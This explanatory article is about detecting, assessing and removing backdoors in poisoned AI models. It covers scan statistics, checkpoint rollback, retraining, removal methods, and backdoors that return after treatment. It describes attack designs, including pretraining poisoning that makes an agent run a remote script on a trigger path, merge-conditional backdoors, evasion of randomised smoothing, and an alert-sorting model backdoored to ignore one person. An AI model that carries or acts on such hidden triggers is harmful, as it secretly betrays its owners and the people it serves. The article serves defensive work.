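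Their approach grew out of an older technique for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds and subtracts whole numbers, keeping only the last two digits, and gets a random 15% of questions wrong. To calculate 17 + 25, the user picks a random number, say 60, and asks for 17 + 60 and 25 − 60. The correct answers are 77 and 65, and asking for 77 + 65 gives 42. All three answers are right about 61% of the time. Repeating this with different random numbers and taking the most common result makes an error very unlikely, even if the program always gets 17 + 25 wrong.

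The 2024 methods apply this idea to models. They query the model on ordinary inputs, where an accurate model must usually be right, and use the outputs to work out the answer for the suspicious input. They need only queries, so it doesn't matter how well the attacker has hidden the backdoor in the weights.

The treatment has two main conditions. The model must be accurate on average, which the owner can check on a random sample of correctly labelled data, and the correct answers must follow a known kind of pattern. One method repairs a single answer at a time when the correct answers are close to a linear or polynomial function of the inputs. Another produces a clean model when they are close to a "Fourier-heavy" function, a class that includes shallow decision trees and rules that depend on only a few inputs. The proofs also assume a known distribution of inputs, such as one where every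 input is equally likely. The treatment is worthwhile only if it takes less work than training a new model.

A simpler method, randomised smoothing, adds small random changes to an input several times and averages the model's answers. In their 2022 paper, Goldwasser and colleagues proved that this can neutralise triggers that change the input only slightly, provided the correct answers vary smoothly as the input changes. But the owner has to know roughly how large the trigger's change is, and an attacker who knows how much noise the owner will add can use a larger change. According to the 2024 paper, a malicious trainer can also corrupt the model's answers to every input near a chosen one, so that averaging them returns the wrong answer.

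Ordinary fine-tuning on clean data does not require this mathematical structure, but it is not guaranteed to remove a backdoor. When Choudhary and colleagues tried it, the attack success rate fell from 80.4% to 3.1% in one combination of model and dataset but stayed above 99% in two others. Accuracy on clean images recovered quickly, so an owner watching only that figure could wrongly conclude that the backdoor was gone. The methods with proofs cannot yet be used on language models, because they require the right answers to follow certain simple kinds of function, and nobody knows how to describe the right answers to open-ended prompts that way.

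## What does a clean result prove, and what should be done with the model?

A clean scan makes poisoning less likely. How much less depends on how likely it was beforehand and on how often the scanner catches this kind of backdoor. Bayes' rule combines the two:

chance of poisoning after a clean scan = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

Imagine 1,000 models with the same history, 100 of them poisoned, so the chance of poisoning before the scan, p, is 10%. A scanner with a detection rate, d, of 80% and a false positive rate, f, of 5% flags 80 of the poisoned models and 45 of the 900 clean ones. Of the 875 models that pass, 20 are poisoned, so a clean scan lowers the chance of poisoning to about 2.3%. Of the 125 it flags, 80 are poisoned, so a flag raises the chance to 64%.

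If the scanner catches only 10% of backdoors of this kind, 90 poisoned models pass along with 855 clean ones. A model that passes then has about a 9.5% chance of being poisoned, so the investigator has learned almost nothing from the scan.

| Chance before the scan | After an alarm (80% detection) | After a clean scan (80% detection) | After a clean scan (10% detection) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 14% | 0.2% | 0.9% |
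| 10% | 64% | 2.3% | 9.5% |
| 50% | 94% | 17% | 49% |

The starting figure is a judgement based on the records. It should be higher if an intruder had write access to the checkpoints than if they only read some logs. It helps to write the figure down before the scan and to show the result for a few other starting figures.

The detection rate is uncertain too. An owner who plants ten test backdoors and finds eight has measured 80%, but the true rate could be as low as about 44%, which would leave a 6% chance of poisoning after a clean scan. The detection rate could be lower still if the attacker's backdoor is unlike the test ones.

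### Scanners with the same blind spot

How much a second clean scan helps depends on whether the two scanners miss the same backdoors. If both have the rates above and their errors are independent, they both miss 20% × 20% = 4% of backdoors, and two clean scans lower the chance of poisoning from 10% to about 0.5%. But if the second scanner misses exactly the backdoors that the first one misses, the chance stays a little above 2%.

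Real scanners often share weaknesses. BAIT and Microsoft's scanner both work best on backdoors that always produce the same answer, so a backdoor whose answers vary could escape both. If the initial chance of a backdoor is 10%, and a fifth of the plausible backdoors are invisible to every scanner the investigator has, no number of clean scans can bring that chance below about 2%. Running the same scanner again with a new random seed can find a backdoor it missed by chance, but not one it is unable to detect.

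A second test adds more if it relies on different evidence from the first, as when an owner follows a model scan by comparing the dataset with an earlier copy. To see how often two scanners miss the same backdoors, an owner can run both on the same set of planted backdoors and count how many neither detects.

### The rule of three

If investigators run a model n times independently and see no failures, they can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. This is called the rule of three. It holds because a model with failure rate r has a (1 − r)ⁿ chance of producing no failures in n trials, which is 5% when r is about 3/n. A thousand clean trials therefore put the rate below about 0.3%. Putting it below one in 100,000, roughly the ceiling Cohere gave for Qwen's odd behaviour, takes about 300,000 clean trials.

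The trials have to be independent. In *Suppression Is Not Erasure*, Fu and Gao (2026) treated a poisoned adapter for a small Qwen model and then saw no malicious commands in 1,000 trials. They give an upper limit of 0.38%, using a formula slightly more conservative than the rule of three. But the trials combined 50 instructions with 20 endings each. If the model tends to respond the same way to every version of an instruction, the test is closer to 50 independent trials, and the rule of three gives a limit of 6%.

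The limit also applies only to prompts like the ones tested, so it doesn't cover a trigger that none of them contained. Suppose a trigger appears in one ordinary prompt in ten million and always works. A test of 300,000 ordinary prompts has about a 3% chance of including it. Testers who missed it would correctly conclude that ordinary users will see the behaviour less than once in 100,000 prompts, but the attacker could still type the trigger and succeed every time.

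Prompts that resemble the trigger sometimes set off the backdoor. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* found that a model trained to respond to one RFC, a numbered internet standards document, responded to a mention of any RFC. But Fu and Gao's larger models were more selective. Their model with 7 billion weights issued the attacker's command every time the prompt contained the exact trigger, and only 12.9% of the time with 20 other endings. Their smallest model issued it 60.4% of the time with those other endings.

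If the investigator suspects a particular trigger, the same rule gives the number of times to try it. Zhan and colleagues tracked backdoors through clean fine-tuning and found that some still worked 7% of the time. The investigator would have to try the trigger for one of those about 43 times to have a 95% chance of seeing it work at least once.

### Weighing the responses

A model's owner may have to act before knowing whether it was poisoned. Suppose a 2.3% chance of poisoning remains after a clean scan, an undiscovered backdoor would cost the company $5 million, and retraining would cost $20,000. The expected loss is $115,000, so retraining is worthwhile if it removes most of the risk.

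| Response | What it requires | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the model with restricted permissions | Limits that cover the feared harm | The model can do harm through its answers alone |
| Return to a pre-incident checkpoint | A checkpoint older than the intrusion | The intrusion began earlier than anyone thought |
| Retrain from verified data | Trusted data, code and starting checkpoint | The starting model or the trusted copy contains poison |
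| Try to remove the backdoor | The weights and some clean data | The backdoor survives, and nobody has the trigger to check |

Restricting permissions is the quickest response and makes most sense for agents. A coding agent without internet access can't download an attacker's program, and if the agent needs approval for each command, a person can refuse. Fu and Gao also tested a filter that examines the structure of commands before they run. It stopped every malicious command in their tests, including commands disguised in six ways, but they say it can't deal with manipulative prose such as phishing messages.

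Other models can do harm through their answers alone. The alert sorter that ignores Alice needs only permission to label alerts, and it can't do its job without that permission. Its owner would have to send the alerts to a second system or a person as well, so they might as well switch the model off until there is a replacement.

### Returning to an earlier checkpoint

Reverting to the original model is easiest when the owner fine-tuned with an adapter and kept the original weights separate. Fu and Gao set part of each poisoned adapter to zero, which cancels everything the adapter adds, and the attack success rate fell to 0% on every model they tested. The owner loses the legitimate fine-tuning too, but doesn't need to know anything about the backdoor.

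With full checkpoints, the owner has to decide how far back to go. Suppose the first alert came on June 20, the earliest suspicious log entry is from June 10, and the intruder used a password that leaked on June 1. The June 9 checkpoint predates the suspicious log entries, but the intruder could have used the password as early as June 1. The owner should therefore go back to the May 31 checkpoint unless other evidence rules out an intrusion between June 1 and June 9.

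Going back that far means repeating about three weeks of training. If this is too expensive, the investigator can replay the training from June 1 to June 9 and compare the data used on those days with an older copy. If the replay reproduces the June 9 checkpoint and the data matches the older copy, that checkpoint is a reasonable choice. The investigator also needs to check the chosen file against a digest that the intruder couldn't change.

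An earlier checkpoint doesn't help if the owner's starting model was already poisoned. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) describes backdoors that entered through pretraining text and survived supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning on clean data. 凤凰网's *新研究发现AI模型规模越大越易被预训练数据投毒，干净数据后训练难清除后门* (2026), a Chinese news report, covers an experiment of this kind by researchers at Berkeley, the University of Illinois and Anthropic. They poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining text so that an agent would run a remote script whenever a file path contained "anthropic".

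When researchers ran each triggered prompt 32 times, the largest agent, with 4 billion weights, wrote the attacker's command at least once for 92.7% of the prompts. If all the prompts were equally likely to work, that would be about 8% per run, so an investigator who tried the right trigger once would probably not see the command.

### Retraining from verified data

Retraining is usually the best choice for a small fine-tuning job, because it takes little computation and doesn't require finding the backdoor. The starting checkpoint, the code and the data all need to match copies from before the intrusion. Searching the data for poison is less reliable than matching it to an earlier copy, because a few dozen missed examples could be enough to plant the backdoor again.

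If no earlier copy of the data exists, the owner may prefer to rebuild the dataset from its original sources. A model trained on the rebuilt dataset still needs the usual tests, because that dataset can also have faults.

### Removing a backdoor with an unknown trigger

Removing a backdoor is most attractive when the owner has no clean checkpoint to return to. A November news report, *Ваш ИИ может быть заминирован* ("Your AI may be mined"; Antipov, 2026), described three new removal methods and said that in some tests they cut the attack success rate from almost 100% to between 0% and 10%. One of them, from *Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference* (Li and Kim, 2026), works without the trigger or a clean copy of the model.

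Li and Kim first studied where a backdoor is stored. In a Llama 2 model, the backdoor still worked when they undid the poisoned changes in the feed-forward parts of fewer than 12 consecutive layers. The association between trigger and behaviour was stored redundantly across many layers.

Their method looks for the parts of the model that any new backdoor would use. They make six pairs of copies of the suspect model and fine-tune both members of a pair on the same ordinary examples. One member also learns a made-up backdoor, such as answering "You are garbage!" to the word "PurpleWolf". For each pair i they calculate

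Δᵢ = weights with the made-up backdoor − weights without it

Both copies contain the attacker's backdoor, if there is one, so it largely cancels out. They then score each channel j, a small group of related weights:

sⱼ = average of ‖Δᵢⱼ‖ + λ × average of max(0, cos(Δᵢⱼ, Δₖⱼ))

The first average measures how much the made-up backdoors changed the channel. The second average compares every two pairs, i and k, and is high when different backdoors changed the channel in the same direction. The number λ, set to 0.01, balances the two. Li and Kim reset the highest-scoring channels to random values and fine-tune the model on about 200 clean examples to repair the damage.

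The tests used two Llama 2 models and five kinds of attack that made the models refuse requests or changed the sentiment of their answers. The table gives the average attack success rate. Pruning sets some weights to zero, and fine-pruning adds further training afterwards.

| Treatment | Refusal, 7 billion weights | Refusal, 13 billion weights | Sentiment, 7 billion weights | Sentiment, 13 billion weights |
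|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.0% | 84.8% | 28.2% | 52.4% |
| Fine-tuning on 200 clean examples | 82.7% | 87.8% | 30.0% | 52.2% |
| Pruning | 65.8% | 75.2% | 13.8% | 44.1% |
| Fine-pruning | 45.6% | 61.8% | 10.9% | 17.9% |
| Li and Kim's method | 6.7% | 26.5% | 2.1% | 3.2% |

The method was much better than the alternatives, but refusal backdoors in the larger model still worked on 19% to 32% of triggered prompts, above the news report's range of 0% to 10%. The treated models mostly kept their abilities. One solved 17.6% of a set of maths problems after treatment, up from 13.6% before, though a model that had never been poisoned solved 23.0%.

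Li and Kim reset 3% of the channels in the smaller model and 8% in the larger one. An owner who doesn't know the trigger can't directly tell how many are enough. The owner could get some indication by planting a harmless backdoor before the treatment and checking whether it disappears, though the attacker's backdoor may be harder to remove.

Simple further training had no effect on the backdoors in these tests, which is consistent with the Sleeper Agents experiment. Training with adapters can be especially poor at removing backdoors. *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (Luong and Chen, 2026) reports that models fine-tuned with LoRA often keep their triggered behaviour. Results also vary between setups. *TARE* (2026), a study of image models, found that the same fine-tuning treatment left an average attack success rate of 1.5% on one set of backdoored models and 36.9% on another.

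Pruning can fail to remove a backdoor, and it can also damage the model. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) tested a one-step pruning method on models with a planted trigger. The method was ineffective or harmful on four of them, and some models without earlier safety training stopped functioning altogether.

Adjusting activations while the model runs has not done better. In *Ghost Hunt* (2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models this way. Directions built from Anthropic's probe questions worked no better than random ones. A direction built from the trigger did better, but an owner would rarely have the trigger. The weight-editing method in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (Kim, Lampos and Drayson, 2026) also assumes the trigger is known. *Ghost Hunt* also warns that multiple-choice tests can miss damage to a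 model's written answers, so an owner should read some of those answers after any treatment.

### Backdoors that come back

A treated model can pass every test and still be easy to poison again. Fu and Gao treated adapters by adding text to the end of prompts and finding the direction in which the adapter's output changed most in each part of the model. They then removed that direction from the weights. Harmless endings such as ", thank you" were enough to find it. The treatment took a few seconds and reduced the attack success rate on new prompts from 70.3% to 0%, but it barely helped on one of the seven models they tested.

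They then fine-tuned the treated model on just five poisoned examples. For comparison, they did the same to the clean base model and to models treated in other ways, including with another of the three methods in Antipov's report.

| Starting point | Before retraining | After one pass | After two passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean base model | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Adapter set to zero | 0% | 0% | 100% |
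| One direction removed | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Method from Antipov's report, two versions | 0% | 92–97% | 100% |
| Fu and Gao's strongest treatment | 0% | 0% | 25% |

Removing one direction hid the backdoor without erasing it. The strongest treatment removes six directions and adds some from a clean adapter. The backdoor still worked 25% of the time in a test of only 12 prompts, and 43% of the time in a larger test. After a third pass, it worked every time.

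An attacker who can still train the model gains little from this shortcut, since two passes over the same five examples also poison a clean model. The result matters more to an owner who treats the weights but leaves a few poisoned examples in the dataset, because the next routine fine-tuning could restore the backdoor. The data therefore needs cleaning too. Most of these results come from a model with half a billion weights, and larger models may behave differently.

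Merging carries a similar risk. An owner can average a suspect model's weights with a clean model's, which weakens the poisoned changes but also the useful ones. *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* (2026) describes an attack in which a model passes a platform's backdoor checks and becomes dangerous only when a user merges it with another. Anyone who merges models should therefore test the merged model rather than rely on scans of the originals.

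### Wording the findings

"The model is clean" claims more than any of these tests can support. "We found no evidence of tampering" is true even if nobody looked. A useful report says what the investigators tested, what they found and what remains possible, with enough detail for a reader to judge the gaps. For the alert sorter, it might read:

An intruder could write to the fine-tuning dataset and the checkpoint storage from May 3 to May 9. Investigators compared all 1,000 training examples with a copy from April 28, and they matched. They then scanned the deployed model with a program that had found 8 of 10 test backdoors in copies of this model and wrongly flagged 1 of 20 clean copies. The scanner did not flag the model. They also inserted each of 5,000 employee names into 20 alerts known to be malicious, and no name made the model miss more alerts than usual. However, the logs for May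 4 are missing, so someone could have swapped a file that day and restored it. The tests would probably miss a trigger based on a topic or a combination of details, and they do not cover poison added before April 28 or already present in the starting model. Before the scan, investigators put the chance of poisoning at 10%. It is now about 2% if the scanner's test results apply to this attacker, but still above 9% if the scanner catches only one in ten backdoors of the kind used. Investigators recommend retraining from the April 28 data and an independently verified starting checkpoint.

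The assessment gives two percentages so that the reader can see how much depends on an assumption nobody can check. The investigators left the dataset comparison and the name test out of the calculation of those percentages because they had no measured detection rate for either. If they had used the comparison to arrive at the 10%, they would have to say so, or a reader might count the same evidence twice.
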